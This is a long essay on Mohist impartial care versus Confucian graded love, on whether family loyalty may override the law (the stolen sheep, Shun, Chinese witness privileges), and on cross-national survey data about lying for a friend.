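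The charge of self-contradiction also fails, because the traveller's wish is partial. He wants a good caretaker for these people because they are his. He can want others to be impartial without intending to be so himself, just as a tax cheat can consistently hope that everyone else pays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to the philosophers Chad Hansen and Bryan Van Norden. It also offers the Mohists a modest defence, that even a partial person has reason to spread the doctrine, since he gains when others adopt it. That is true, but it gives him no reason to practise impartial care himself.

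Fraser has a better defence. When the critics asked whether people could use impartial care, they probably meant as a policy for a whole society. The Mohists assumed that anyone who chooses a way of acting chooses it for everyone, so they thought it incoherent to want it from others but not from oneself. On this interpretation, the traveller is choosing what sort of society to live in. He knows that he will sometimes leave home and sometimes be the friend who stays behind, and he has good reason to want friends to look after each other's families. But a society in which people do this reliably while putting their own families first would serve him just as well.

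The critics next ask whether the reasoning still holds for rulers. The Mohists answer by describing two rulers. The first says that caring for his subjects as for himself would go against human feeling, because life is as short as a glimpse of galloping horses through a crack. He lets his people go hungry. The second believes that a good ruler puts his subjects before himself, and he feeds the hungry and nurses the sick. The Mohists say that in a year of plague, with many people lying dead in the ditches, everyone would choose to live under the second ruler.

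They are surely right about that, but the good ruler is not impartial between himself and his subjects, because he puts them first, as people in charge of others often should. A ship's captain may have a duty to leave a wreck last, but that duty doesn't require him to love the passengers' children as his own. Mencius also blamed King Xuan for neglecting his subjects, so a Confucian could accept nearly all of this argument. It supports even-handedness in public office but has little bearing on how a private person should divide his care. The bad ruler is also a weak test, because he cares for nobody but himself. A harder case would be a ruler who feeds all his subjects but gives the best posts to his nephews. The Mohists have a separate argument against such favouritism, which is that incompetent relatives govern badly.

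### The filial son

Another critic in chapter 16 asks whether impartial care would harm a man's parents and so conflict with filial piety. Of the five objections in the chapter, Defoort considers this the only one that challenges the value of impartial care as well as its practicability. The Mohists answer by starting from what a filial son already wants:

1. A filial son wants other people to care for his parents and benefit them, and does not want anyone to hate or harm them.
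2. People return the treatment they receive. The Mohists quote an old poem in which someone receives a peach and gives back a plum.
3. A son who wants others to benefit his parents should therefore begin by benefiting theirs.

This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because a Confucian can accept it without changing how he feels about anybody. But it also does the least to show that other people's parents matter as much as one's own. The son helps his neighbours' parents for the sake of his own, and if helping them brought nothing in return, he would have no further reason to do it.

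The argument also doesn't cover the orphans and childless old people whom the Mohists wanted to support. A childless old man, for example, has no son to return the favour. Nor is it clear from the argument how much a son should do for other people's parents. The Mohists ask only whether he should begin by loving them or by hating them, and an occasional gift might earn his own parents as much goodwill as a lifetime of equal devotion.

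### Two parents and two children

People who favour those close to them can do badly by their own standards, and we can calculate when. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either benefit their own child or give the other parent's child a somewhat larger benefit. Call the parents Ana and Ben, and suppose each can give their own child 2 units of benefit or the other's child 3.

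Ana wants what is best for her own child. If Ben helps his own child, Ana's child gets 2 units if Ana helps her and nothing if Ana doesn't. If Ben helps Ana's child, she gets 5 units if Ana helps her too and 3 if Ana doesn't. Whatever Ben does, Ana's child is 2 units better off if Ana helps her. Ben can reason the same way about his child, so both parents help their own children and each child gets 2 units. If each had helped the other's child, each child would have got 3.

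| What the parents do | Benefit to Ana's child and Ben's child if outside help is worth 3 | Benefit to each if outside help is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both help their own child | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Both help the other's child | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Both help Ana's child | 5 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both help Ben's child | 0 and 5 | 0 and 3 |

Ana and Ben each do the best they can for their own child, as partiality requires, and as a result both children do worse. Parfit called a theory with this defect "directly collectively self-defeating". He thought this was a serious fault because a morality should at least work when everyone follows it, and he concluded that common-sense morality needs revising.

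Now suppose that parents know their own children's needs best. Ana knows what her daughter is afraid of and which foods make her ill, and Ben does not, so his help is worth only 1 unit to her. The same is true of Ana's help to Ben's child. If both parents help their own children, each child still gets 2. If both help the other's child out of principle, each child gets only 1, which reverses the earlier result.

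This counts against a rule of always helping other people's children, but not against equal concern. A parent who cared equally about both children would help the other's child when that was worth 3, and her own when outside help was worth only 1. Equal concern therefore leads parents to favour their own children whenever they are best placed to help them. This is mostly true of feeding a toddler or sitting up with a sick child. Flood defences are more like the original case, since a dyke that all the families build together protects each house better than a private wall.

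It also doesn't follow from the numbers that Ana ought to love both children equally. If she and Ben could talk and trust each other, they could agree to exchange help purely for the sake of their own children, as the Mohists advised the filial son to do for his parents. If Ben can't be relied on, Ana risks leaving her own child with nothing by helping his, who would get 5 units. That total is higher than the 4 units they produce when each helps their own child, but few people would blame her for refusing. Under a moderate revision of common-sense morality, parents should co-operate in such cases as long as enough others do, and otherwise put their own children first.

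An orphan next door would change the example more. If Ana and Ben each help only their own child, the orphan gets nothing, and he has no parent to offer them anything in exchange. Suppose he is so hungry that Ana's help would be worth 4 units to him. If she cares equally about all three children, she will help him before giving her own child another 2 units. If she is partial, she may not help him, and no agreement with Ben gives her a reason to.

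### Could people live this way?

In chapters 15 and 16, critics compare practising impartial care to carrying Mount Tai across a river. Mencius used nearly the same feat as his example of something a person truly cannot do. The Mohists reply that nobody has ever carried Mount Tai, but the ancient sage-kings did practise impartial care. Yu dug channels and built dykes that protected people in every direction, including foreign tribes. King Wen stopped powerful men from seizing farmers' grain and livestock. King Tang offered himself as a sacrifice during a drought. Wen and his successor Wu rewarded the good and punished the wicked without favouring their own relatives. In chapter 16 the Mohists mention six sage-kings but give examples from only four. They admit they know of these kings through writings on bamboo and silk and inscriptions on metal and stone.

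Even if the records are accurate, they describe how rulers governed. A king can protect every village from floods and refuse to pardon a guilty cousin, and still love his own son more than any other child.

The Mohists answer a different objection, that impartial care is possible but too hard, with stories about rulers who changed their subjects' habits. The sinologist Taeko Brooks lists the two objections and their replies separately in an outline of chapter 15. King Ling of Chu liked slender waists, so his courtiers ate one meal a day until they had to lean on a wall to stand up. Duke Wen of Jin liked rough clothing, so his ministers came to court in sheepskin. King Goujian of Yue set fire to a boat and beat the drum for his soldiers to advance, and more than a hundred of them died in the flames. The Mohists argue that if people will do all this to please a ruler, they will surely practise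 something that benefits them. In their view, a ruler need only reward impartial care and punish its opposite, and people will take to it as naturally as fire rises and water runs downhill.

The stories show that rulers can change behaviour, but they are poor evidence that rulers can change feelings, since a courtier may eat less to please the king without wanting less food. The philosophers David Nivison and Bryan Van Norden inferred from such passages that the Mohists thought human nature infinitely malleable, or that there is no such thing as human nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the Mohists needed only the weaker assumption that people respond to good leadership and incentives. That assumption is enough if impartial care means leaving other people's property alone and supporting orphans. If it means caring about strangers exactly as much as about one's own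 children, Fraser thinks achieving it would take "a heroic feat of social engineering", and the story of King Ling's court does not suggest that a ruler could do it.

### Does impartial care make better sons?

The Mohists counted unfilial sons and unloving fathers among the evils that impartial care would cure. The philosopher Loy Hui-chieh doubts that it could, and Dan Robins sets out his objection in *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*. On Loy's account, the Mohists explain every evil on their list as people harming others to benefit themselves or their own group, and impartial care works by stopping the harm. This explanation fits thieves and invaders. But a man who never harms his father, and even sends him money every month, can still be a bad son because he never visits and despises his father's company. Filial piety involves more than benefit and harm, so only stopping people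 from harming each other would not produce it.

Robins replies that the Mohists describe unfilial sons as harming their fathers in only one passage of the three chapters, in chapter 14. In chapter 15 they say only that a father and son who do not care for each other will not be loving and filial. Robins concludes that the Mohists avoided the problem in the later versions, whether or not they noticed it. In the discussion below the post, Loy answers that if the Mohists were serious about the single explanation in chapter 14, they must count an unfilial son as another person who harms somebody for gain. He grants that the other two chapters also involve helping people.

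Robins is probably right about the texts, but part of the objection still stands. Although a son must care about his father to be filial, caring about everybody isn't necessarily enough. He might care about his father exactly as much as about every other old man, which is what Mencius accused Mohists of doing. To be filial, he also needs a reason to look after his father in particular.

Robins's own article, *Mohist Care*, may supply the reason. A commenter on the post quotes him as saying that people who care inclusively would show it "by committing themselves to collective norms". If everyone cares about the old, they might all support a custom that makes each old man's children responsible for him and requires the respect and attention expected of a good son. The Mohists' list of family virtues then makes sense, but impartial care produces those virtues only with the help of customs that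 treat fathers and strangers differently.

### How much care did the Mohists demand?

The Mohists may have wanted people to treat everyone equally, to care equally about everyone but treat people differently, or to have some concern for everyone. Van Norden interprets them most strictly, as saying that each of us should be equally concerned for everyone's well-being and is equally obligated to promote it, whatever our relationship to them. Equal obligations would leave very little room for treating one's own father differently.

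This is hard to reconcile with the end of chapter 16, where the Mohists recommend impartial care to anyone who wants to be a kind father, a filial son or a loyal minister, since a son owes filial duties to his own parents and not to every old person. Fraser also notes that the people the Mohists promised special help were those without families. He infers that the Mohists expected families to look after everyone else, and that only rulers had to work equally for all.

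Later Mohists explicitly rejected equal treatment. In "The Greater Choosing", chapter 44 of the *Mozi*, they distinguish treating some relations "thickly" from treating others "thinly". Kim's example is a parent who does more for her own child than for one on the other side of the world. Other passages in the chapter show why the Mohists had to separate care from benefit. They wanted people to care equally about past, present and future generations, but nobody can do much for the dead. They also gave the example of a father who loves his son and provides music because he wrongly believes that it will benefit him.

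The intermediate reading requires equal help only for people in urgent need. Robins tests it with the case of an elderly couple who would be destitute if their children stopped supporting them. If this support counts as help for people in need, the children must be equally concerned to support every other old couple, which the Mohists clearly did not expect. If it doesn't count because the couple are not yet in need, the children could stop supporting them without breaking the rule, and would have a duty to help only once their parents were destitute. A defender could say that people should care equally about all old couples but make each couple's own children responsible for them. The children's extra duty would then come from this arrangement, as the duty to visit did in Loy's case.

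Equal concern has more support, because it fits the formula in chapter 15 about regarding other people's families as one's own, and later Mohists accepted it openly. It is less clear that the Mohists had any measure of concern in mind in the earlier chapters. They never weigh a son's interests against a stranger's there, and in practice they mostly ask for ordinary decency. The same commenter on Robins's post suggests that they meant something closer to "if people cared about each other they wouldn't act this way".

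The early Mohists' arguments and examples therefore support concern for everyone and practical help for people who have no family. The wording of their formula suggests equal concern, but at most as an ideal. The later Mohists made equal concern their doctrine and combined it with unequal help. There is no good evidence that Mohists in either period wanted people to treat everyone alike.

Many scholars, including Defoort, Loy and Back, think that by the end of chapter 16 impartial care covers everyone without qualification. Kim argues that it leaves out robbers, relying on later Mohists who said that people should hate robbers and even that killing a robber is not killing a person. But these Mohists also said that if you know one of two men is a robber but not which, you have no grounds for hating the robber's companion. Chapter 16 gives Kim some support, because the Mohists there praise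 Yu's war against the unruly Miao people as an example of impartial care.

Kim thinks that the later Mohists would also have withdrawn their love from innocent people if the world gained enough by it. They defined humaneness as loving people as one loves oneself, not as one loves a horse, for its usefulness. Kim accepts that people have value for their own sake under this definition, but argues that it protects them only while they are among those to be loved, and that whether they are depends on what benefits the world. The evidence about innocent people is weaker than the evidence about robbers, and much of it depends on a line about two ordinary people, Huo and Zang. Ian Johnston translates the line as a rhetorical question implying that one must stop loving them if the world benefits, while Fraser translates it as a statement that one cannot stop. The Chinese allows both readings, and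 Kim prefers Johnston's because it fits what the Mohists say elsewhere about benefit.

### What is left of the quarrel with Confucians?

On the milder reading, Confucians and Mohists would usually behave alike but give different reasons. Both would feed their own parents before a stranger's, leave the neighbours' property alone and expect a good king to provide for orphans. A Mohist can defend putting family first only if the custom is good for everybody. Fraser argues that the Mohists counted good relations between fathers and sons as part of that general good, so they could value filial piety for itself. But they would have to value every family's filial piety alike. A Confucian can say that his father has a claim on him that would remain even if honouring it did the world no good.

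An example from Parfit separates the two positions. Clare loves her child strongly, and it is better for everyone if parents love their children this way. One day her love leads her to give her child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Parfit suggests that Clare acts wrongly but is not to blame, because it would be wrong for her to lose the love that made her do it. A Mohist who believed in equal concern could agree, but a Confucian would be more likely to say that Clare did nothing wrong, at least if the stranger's need was not desperate.

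The two schools also disagreed about what is good for people. In chapter 25 of the Mozi, the Mohists ask whether lavish funerals enrich the poor, increase the population or bring order, and conclude that they do not. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, replied that elaborate funerals meet the emotional needs of the living. This is a fair criticism of Mohists who counted only food, shelter and safety as goods. But the Mohists also complained, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that noblemen were meeting their emotional needs with the labour of people who lacked food. Someone who gave equal weight to the grieving nobleman and the hungry farmer would still have to decide how much a funeral matters compared with food.

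Finally, the Mohists did not trust the family as a source of moral standards. In chapter 4 they observe that the world has many parents but few humane ones, so if everybody took their parents as a model, most would be copying inhumane people. They thought the same of teachers and rulers. They did not trust custom either. In chapter 25 they describe a country where people ate their firstborn sons, supposedly for the good of the younger brothers, and abandoned their grandmothers once their grandfathers had died. The people there thought this was proper. The Mohists looked instead to Heaven, which they believed wanted everyone to benefit.

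A Confucian can agree that some parents are wicked and still hold that most children learn to love at home. But a son can't use love of family to judge when his family has asked too much of him. He needs a standard from outside the family, even if he doesn't believe in the Mohists' Heaven and even if every stranger matters less to him than his father does.

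## May family loyalty override the law?

A man who feeds his mother before a stranger is at least giving away his own food. If he hides a sheep that his father stole, his loyalty harms the sheep's owner. Such cases are the hardest for graded love because the relative is exempt from a rule that protects other people.

The answer depends largely on what the loyal relative does. Suppose a woman knows that her brother robbed a shop. She can stay silent, neither going to the police nor answering their questions. She can actively conceal the crime by hiding him, burning his clothes or giving him a false alibi. If she is the chief of police, she can use her office to close the case. Anyone who advises her, whether a friend, a lawyer or a language model, needs to know which of these she has in mind.

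### The stolen sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, the Duke of She boasts to Confucius about a man known as Upright Gong, who reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that upright people where he comes from are different: "fathers cover up for their sons, and sons cover up for their fathers". He says uprightness is found in this. The quotation is from Edward Slingerland's translation, which *Episode 13 of "This Is the Way"* reproduces.

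The verb Confucius uses, *yin*, can mean hiding something or merely leaving it unsaid. Staying silent is enough to contrast with Gong, who went to the authorities. Confucius does not mention lying to a magistrate or hiding the sheep, and he does not approve of the theft. The scholar Liao Mingchun has proposed that *yin* here means "rectify", so that fathers and sons correct each other. That reading would remove the conflict between family loyalty and the law, but it goes against the traditional interpretation.

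Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, keeps the traditional meaning but argues that the son should confront his father about the theft, and that a father is more likely to listen to a son who has not denounced him. This is a good reason to speak to the father first, but a poor one to stay silent forever if he keeps the sheep. In *Analects* 4.18, Confucius tells children to remain respectful when their parents ignore their advice.

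Confucius may never have had this conversation. Weingarten (2014), in *Delinquent Fathers and Philology*, argues that the passage most likely derives from a version in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, a collection that scholars in the state of Qin compiled around 239 BCE, or from a closely related text. In that version, Gong reports his father and then offers to die in his place. He tells the executioner that he has been both honest and filial, and the king spares him. Confucius complains that Gong has used one father to win a reputation twice. He is criticizing a man who informs to look good, so his view of a reluctant witness remains unclear.

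Han Fei, a Legalist philosopher of the third century BCE, used the story against Confucians. In his version, a minister has Gong executed for wronging his father, and afterwards nobody in the state of Chu reports crimes. The owner of one sheep can perhaps bear the loss, but punishing informers makes every other owner less safe.

### Shun's father and brother

Mencius's cases concern the sage-king Shun, who loved his father, Gusou, and half-brother, Xiang, even though they had repeatedly tried to murder him. In James Legge's translation of *Mencius* 5A1 (*Wan Zhang I* in the Chinese Text Project), Shun still longs for his parents at fifty.

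In Mencius 7A35, a disciple, Tao Ying, asks what would happen if Shun were emperor, Gao Yao were his judge, and Shun's father, Gusou, killed a man. Mencius says that Gao Yao would simply arrest Gusou. Tao Ying asks whether Shun would forbid it, and Mencius replies that Shun could not, because Gao Yao had the authority to act. Shun would throw away the empire like a worn-out sandal, carry his father off in secret and live with him by the sea, happily and with no thought of the throne.

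Shun refuses to use his office to protect his father, and he gives up more than most loyal sons could. But he does more than stay silent. He helps a killer escape, leaves the dead man's family without justice and deprives his subjects of a good ruler.

*What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?* describes one interpretation, on which Mencius wants to show that Shun can satisfy both his duties as emperor and his love for his family. Jiang (2020), in *Ambivalence of Family and Disunity of Virtues in Mencius' Political Philosophy*, instead distinguishes two sides of Mencius. On the "extensionist" side, love of family grows into good government. On the "sacrificialist" side, the two can conflict irreconcilably, and a person must sacrifice himself to protect his family. Jiang's interpretation fits this passage better, since Gao Yao never gets his prisoner. But Shun also sacrifices the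 victim's claim to justice, which isn't his to give up.

In 5A3 another disciple, Wan Zhang, complains that Shun banished or executed four notorious wrongdoers but made his brother Xiang, who was as bad as any of them, lord of Youbi. He asks what the people of Youbi had done to deserve this. Mencius answers that a humane man bears no grudge against his brother and wants him to be rich and honoured. He adds that Shun's officials governed Youbi and passed the revenue on to Xiang, who had no real power there and so could not mistreat anyone.

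The officials make the arrangement less harmful, and Mencius evidently thought they were necessary. But Xiang still lives on other people's taxes because his brother is emperor, while men guilty of similar crimes go into exile. Shun could have used his own money to keep Xiang in comfort.

| Passage | Staying silent | Actively concealing | Using public office for kin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analects* 13.18 | Approved | Approved only if *yin* means more than silence | Not mentioned |
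| *Mencius* 7A35 | Not discussed | Approved, once Shun has given up the throne | Rejected |
| *Mencius* 5A3 | Not discussed | Not discussed | Approved, if the relative has no real power |

### The Mohist who executed his son

The *Lüshi chunqiu* also contains a Mohist counterpart to Shun. Fu Tun, a leader of the Mohists, was living in Qin when his son killed a man. King Hui told Fu Tun that he had already ordered the officials to spare the young man because Fu Tun was old and had no other son. Fu Tun replied that Mohist law required death for killers and punishment for people who injured others, in order to prevent killing and injury. He said he had to carry out that law even though the king had granted mercy, and he had his son put to death. The *Lüshi chunqiu* praises him as *gong*, "public-spirited" or "impartial", because he upheld the law although a man is naturally partial to his son.

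Fu Tun had a fair objection to the pardon, because the king had spared the killer for his father's sake, and a killer with an unknown father would presumably have died. But Fu Tun's own doctrine may not have required the execution. A Mohist who cared equally about everyone would also care about the killer, and would want his death only if it protected other people. Fu Tun believed that it did. Someone who doubted this could reject the king's favouritism and still want a law that spared every killer's life.

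It also seems wrong for Fu Tun to decide his own son's case. Judges in many countries must withdraw when a relative is on trial. The rule guards against a father who is too lenient, and also against one who is too harsh because he wants to look impartial. Mencius came close to this idea when he left the arrest to Gao Yao.

### Do these texts license corruption?

Around 2002 the Chinese philosopher Liu Qingping began publishing articles that blamed Confucian family ethics for officials who bend the law for their relatives and give them jobs. Guo Qiyong, a scholar of Confucianism at Wuhan University, answered him, and philosophers and lawyers joined the debate, first in China and later in the United States.

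Liu (2009), in *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?*, accepts considerable partiality. If his mother and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he might save his mother, and he thinks this would wrong nobody. But he thinks it would be wrong to trample on the stranger to reach her. His principle is "harm no one and benefit human beings", and he argues that all three Confucian cases break it. The stolen sheep may have been everything a poor family owned. Shun's flight denies justice to the murdered man and his children. Liu objects to Xiang's appointment because Xiang was neither competent nor virtuous, though he would not object to a ruler appointing a competent brother, as President Kennedy did if Robert Kennedy was qualified.

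Liu asks the defenders of Shun whether they would still defend him if Gusou had maliciously killed their own innocent parent. This is his best argument, because family love also gives the victim's son a claim against Gusou. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, forbids a son to live under the same sky as his father's killer. Under graded love, then, Shun should hide Gusou and the victim's son should hunt him down. To decide between them, a judge needs a standard that does not depend on who is related to whom.

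The American philosopher Bryan Van Norden defends Shun by arguing that relatives may shield a murderer who is no longer a threat. Liu replies with the example of a Chinese official who embezzles public money, resigns and moves to the United States, where he lives harmlessly with his family. By Van Norden's reasoning, the official's relatives could rightly protect him from prosecution, but Liu is sure that most ordinary Chinese people would want him brought to justice.

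Liu's principle works less well as an argument against the son's silence. He says that leaving a stranger to drown while he saves his mother harms nobody, but he condemns a son who fails to help the owner of the sheep. He can reply that the silence protects the father's undeserved gain, but the son could return the sheep or pay for it without informing on anybody. The owner would then lose nothing, and the public would lose only whatever deterrence the father's punishment would have provided.

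Guo's defence is strongest here. In Zhang and Guo's *亲亲相隐与《〈儒家伦理新批判〉之批判》*, an interview about the debate, he recalls the Cultural Revolution, when he saw fathers and sons turn on each other and students abuse their teachers. He argues that no one is safe where relatives inform on each other, and that Confucians had long resisted rulers who rewarded informers and punished whole families for one member's crime. He also distinguishes genuine human feeling from favours done for private advantage, which he says Confucians opposed. He cites Taiwan as evidence that family privilege and honest government can coexist, since it protects relatives who conceal one another but still imprisoned its former leader Chen Shui-bian for corruption.

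A stranger with no interest in Confucius could accept this argument for silence, since everyone benefits from being able to trust their family. The argument supports Shun's escape much less well, and it doesn't support Xiang's fief at all, which looks like the favouritism that Guo says Confucians opposed.

Ancient stories can't settle whether Confucian ethics causes corruption, which is an empirical question. Research has found no stable or direct relationship between filial values and corruption. Deference to power and assertive materialism predict corruption better, and China ranks high on both. Guo complains that blaming Confucius lets today's institutions and corrupt officials off lightly. These points weaken Liu's explanation of Chinese corruption, but not his moral objection. An official who hides his father's murder of an innocent man wrongs the victim even in a country with little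 corruption.

The philosopher Deng Xiaomang reopened the dispute in 2006, partly over Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Euthyphro prosecutes his father over the death of a labourer. Deng thought Socrates approved of the prosecution and Guo thought Socrates was mocking it, but neither reading settles whether Euthyphro was right to prosecute.

Some proposals from the Confucian side would also satisfy Liu, since they give relatives loyal help but no exemption from the rules. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames suggest that parents whose child has shoplifted should go back to the shop with the child and let the child sort things out with the shopkeeper. Ni Peimin suggests that Shun could have visited his father in prison and given Xiang a decent living instead of a fief.

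### Kindness inside the gate, duty outside it

Defenders of Confucianism often cite a saying from the *Book of Rites* that seems to settle conflicts between family loyalty and the law: inside the gate of the family, kindness covers over duty, and outside it, duty cuts kindness off. A bamboo manuscript of about 300 BCE, from a tomb at Guodian, has almost the same words. Both texts use the saying to explain why a man mourns his father for three years out of kindness and his ruler for the same period out of duty. Applying it to crime extends it well beyond mourning.

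It also leaves unclear whether a crime counts as inside or outside the family. If the victim decides this, the theft of a neighbour's sheep is outside the family, so duty should come first and Gong was right to report it. But if it depends on the tie between the witness and the thief, the theft is a family matter and Gong should have kept quiet.

A better way is to go by the role in which a person acts. As a son, Gong may put kindness first, but a magistrate trying the case acts for the public and must put duty first, even if the thief is his father. On this reading, Shun was right not to stop Gao Yao but wrong to give Xiang a fief, because he did that as emperor. This is the most useful version of the saying for government, though it means rejecting Mencius's defence of the fief. It still doesn't settle how far a private person's kindness may go, since a son who burns the evidence is acting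 as a son just as much as one who stays silent.

### What the law permits

Chinese emperors wrote the principle of the sheep story into law. An edict of 66 BCE exempted from punishment children who hid their parents, wives who hid their husbands and grandchildren who hid their grandparents. Parents who hid their children had less protection, since capital cases went to a higher official. The Tang Code of 653 covered a much wider circle of relatives, along with other members of the household. They could hide one another, and even warn a relative of an approaching arrest. The exemption did not cover rebellion or treason.

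The Tang Code also punished people who informed on their parents. With a few exceptions such as treason, a son who accused his father faced death by strangulation, so Upright Gong could have been executed for reporting that his father stole a sheep. Critics have therefore called the old system oppressive and very different from modern privileges, which a witness may waive. Guo replies that rights and duties always contain each other, but a son whose father beats him can speak out only if silence is a right rather than a duty.

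In *Reframing the issue in 13.18 of the analects of Confucius*, Yang thinks both sides of the modern debate misread the sheep story and interprets it through family privileges in criminal trials. Guo sought such a privilege by drafting a proposal to restore legal protection for relatives, which Peng Fuchun, a delegate to China's national legislature, submitted in 2007. Zhang and Guo recount that a 2011 draft amendment let courts compel witnesses to appear "except for the defendant's spouse, parents and children". The drafters explained that forcing these relatives to testify against a defendant would damage family relationships.

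The exemption became law through the National People's Congress' *Second Amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law* (2012), which took effect in January 2013. It is now in Article 193 of the Criminal Procedure Law, which was last amended in October 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*. The exemption does not cover brothers, sisters or grandparents.

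Even for a spouse, parent or child, the exemption is narrower than a right to silence. An (2026) reports in *刑诉法四修，轻微犯罪记录封存等仍“缺席”* that the same law requires everyone who knows about a case to testify. The police can question a wife at home, and prosecutors can use her statement at trial without her attending. The exemption may then hurt the husband, because his lawyer cannot cross-examine her. At the corruption trial of the politician Bo Xilai in 2013, prosecutors relied on statements by his wife, Gu Kailai, who refused to appear.

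A new draft amendment could change this. Sun, Li and Liu (2026) report in *禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改* that a court could no longer base a verdict on the earlier statement of a witness who refuses to appear if it cannot confirm that the statement is true. They do not mention relatives, but if the rule covers them, prosecutors would find it harder to use a wife's words without bringing her to court. The legislature first considered the draft on 2 November 2026. Later that month, according to Legal Daily's *夯实程序法治根基 擘画刑事程序新图景* (2026), scholars were still discussing changes to it, including limits on judges' power to decide whether a witness needs to appear.

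Other legal systems differ on which relatives may refuse to testify. In Germany and Taiwan, spouses and a range of close relatives may refuse. In American federal courts, a wife may refuse to testify against her husband in a criminal trial, but nearly all of these courts reject a similar privilege for parents and children. Upright Gong could therefore have to testify against his father in an American federal court, whereas Chinese law would let him refuse to appear in court.

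Laws differ more on hiding a relative. German law does not punish people who shield a family member from prosecution, and Taiwanese law reduces or waives the penalty for hiding one. Mainland China's Criminal Law has no such exemption, so a modern Shun who hid his father by the sea would commit a crime there. None of these countries gives a witness the right to lie in court for a parent, let alone for a friend, as in a well-known survey question. Nor may a judge or police officer drop a case because the suspect is a relative.

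Privileges for relatives are most dangerous when the victim is also a member of the family. If a wife is the only witness when her husband beats their child, her silence protects him at the child's expense. The old saying about the gate does not help the child, because father and child are both inside it. English courts usually cannot force a wife to testify against her husband, but they can if he is accused of assaulting her or a child under 16.

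## Do some nations put friends before rules?

Courts forbid witnesses to lie for their friends, but people disagree about how much a friend may ask. In the best-known comparison of countries, 97 per cent of Swiss respondents sided with the rule over a friend, compared with 32 per cent of Venezuelans. These figures come only from managers and office staff judging a single story about a car accident.

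### A questionnaire for Harvard students

The story first appeared in Stouffer and Toby's *Role Conflict and Personality* (1951). They used Parsons's distinction between universalism and particularism to compare individuals rather than nations. In February 1950 they gave a short questionnaire with four dilemmas to 648 undergraduates at Harvard and Radcliffe, nearly all from the same course. A passenger knows that his friend was speeding when he hit a pedestrian. A drama critic has to review a bad play in which a friend has invested his savings. A doctor has small doubts about the health of a friend who wants more insurance. A man who has just left a secret board meeting could save a friend from ruin by tipping him off.

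The answers fell roughly along a single scale, so students who favoured the friend in one dilemma were more likely to favour him in the others. The scale also helped to predict their answers to dilemmas from college life. At the rule-keeping end, 7 per cent of students said they would raise a friend's failing exam mark to a pass, compared with 49 per cent at the other end. For hiding a library book until the friend could collect it, the figures were 16 and 70 per cent.

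Another dilemma concerned an exam supervisor who catches a friend cheating. When Stouffer and Toby added a strict second supervisor and an even chance of exposure, fewer students protected the friend. Risk also complicates comparisons between countries, because lying to a court is riskier in some than in others, and people who refuse to lie for a friend may do so because they respect the oath or because they expect to get caught.

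Stouffer and Toby did not claim that the students represented anyone else. They also pointed out that people asked about "a close friend" think of their own friendships, which vary in closeness. They hoped the study would be a "brake on the enthusiasm" of anyone expecting quick progress.

### The car and the pedestrian

The management writers Fons Trompenaars and Charles Hampden-Turner later put the same kind of question to employees around the world. In their version, a close friend is driving you through a city when his car strikes a pedestrian. The speed limit there is 20 miles per hour, and you know that he was doing 35 or more. Nobody else saw the accident. Your friend's lawyer says that if you testify under oath that he was only going 20, you may save him from serious consequences.

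You then answer two questions. The first is what right your friend has to expect your protection: a definite right, some right, or no right. The second is what you think you would do, given your obligations as a sworn witness and as a friend: testify that he was doing 20, or not. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner (1997), in *Riding the Waves of Culture*, combine the two answers in the same way as Stouffer and Toby:

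| Your friend's right to expect the false testimony | You would give it | You would not give it |
|---|---|---|
| Definite right | Particularist | Particularist |
| Some right | Particularist | Universalist |
| No right | Universalist | Universalist |

The published percentage for a country is the share of its respondents who count as universalists, which is not quite the same as the share who would refuse to lie. Respondents who think the friend has no right to the lie count as universalists even if they would tell it, and those who think the friend has a definite right to it count as particularists even if they would refuse. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner overlook this when they write that two-thirds of Venezuelans would lie to protect their friend.

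The figures below come from the second edition of their book (1997, reprinted with corrections in 1998). The first column covers all 31 countries in the car chart. The other two give those countries' figures, where the book has them, for a journalist reviewing a friend's bad restaurant and for the insurance doctor.

| Country | Car accident (% universalist) | Restaurant review (%) | Insurance doctor (%) |
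|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Canada | 93 | 69 | 66 |
| Ireland | 92 | 57 | 70 |
| Sweden | 92 | 65 | 67 |
| Australia | 91 | 69 | – |
| United Kingdom | 91 | 58 | 60 |
| Netherlands | 90 | 61 | – |
| Romania | 88 | 68 | 44 |
| Germany | 87 | 61 | – |
| Hungary | 85 | 67 | 57 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| Brazil | 79 | – | – |
| Spain | 75 | 54 | 61 |
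| Poland | 74 | 43 | 59 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Nigeria | 73 | 60 | 52 |
| Argentina | 70 | – | – |
| Singapore | 69 | 52 | 48 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| Cuba | 65 | – | – |
| Mexico | 64 | 59 | – |
| Greece | 61 | 57 | 56 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 54 | 65 |
| India | 54 | 48 | 53 |
| Bulgaria | 54 | – | 35 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Nepal | 36 | – | – |
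| Venezuela | 32 | – | 39 |

China and the United States differ by 46 points on the car accident, but both are at 57 per cent on the insurance doctor. Japanese and Indonesian respondents were stricter than Americans about insurance. The Czech figure drops from 83 per cent on the car to 24 per cent on insurance. Across the 23 countries with figures for both dilemmas, the correlation is about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some countries are more consistent, such as Switzerland, which is near the top of all three columns, and South Korea, which is low in all three.

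Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner accept that the kind of rule matters. They suggest that Japanese and Indonesian respondents saw the insurance case as a choice between a friend and loyalty to their company, rather than between a friend and the law. They also joke that French managers bend the rules about traffic but not about food, but their data don't support this. France's figure drops from 73 to 63 per cent on the restaurant question, and the country rises in the ranking only because most others fall further.

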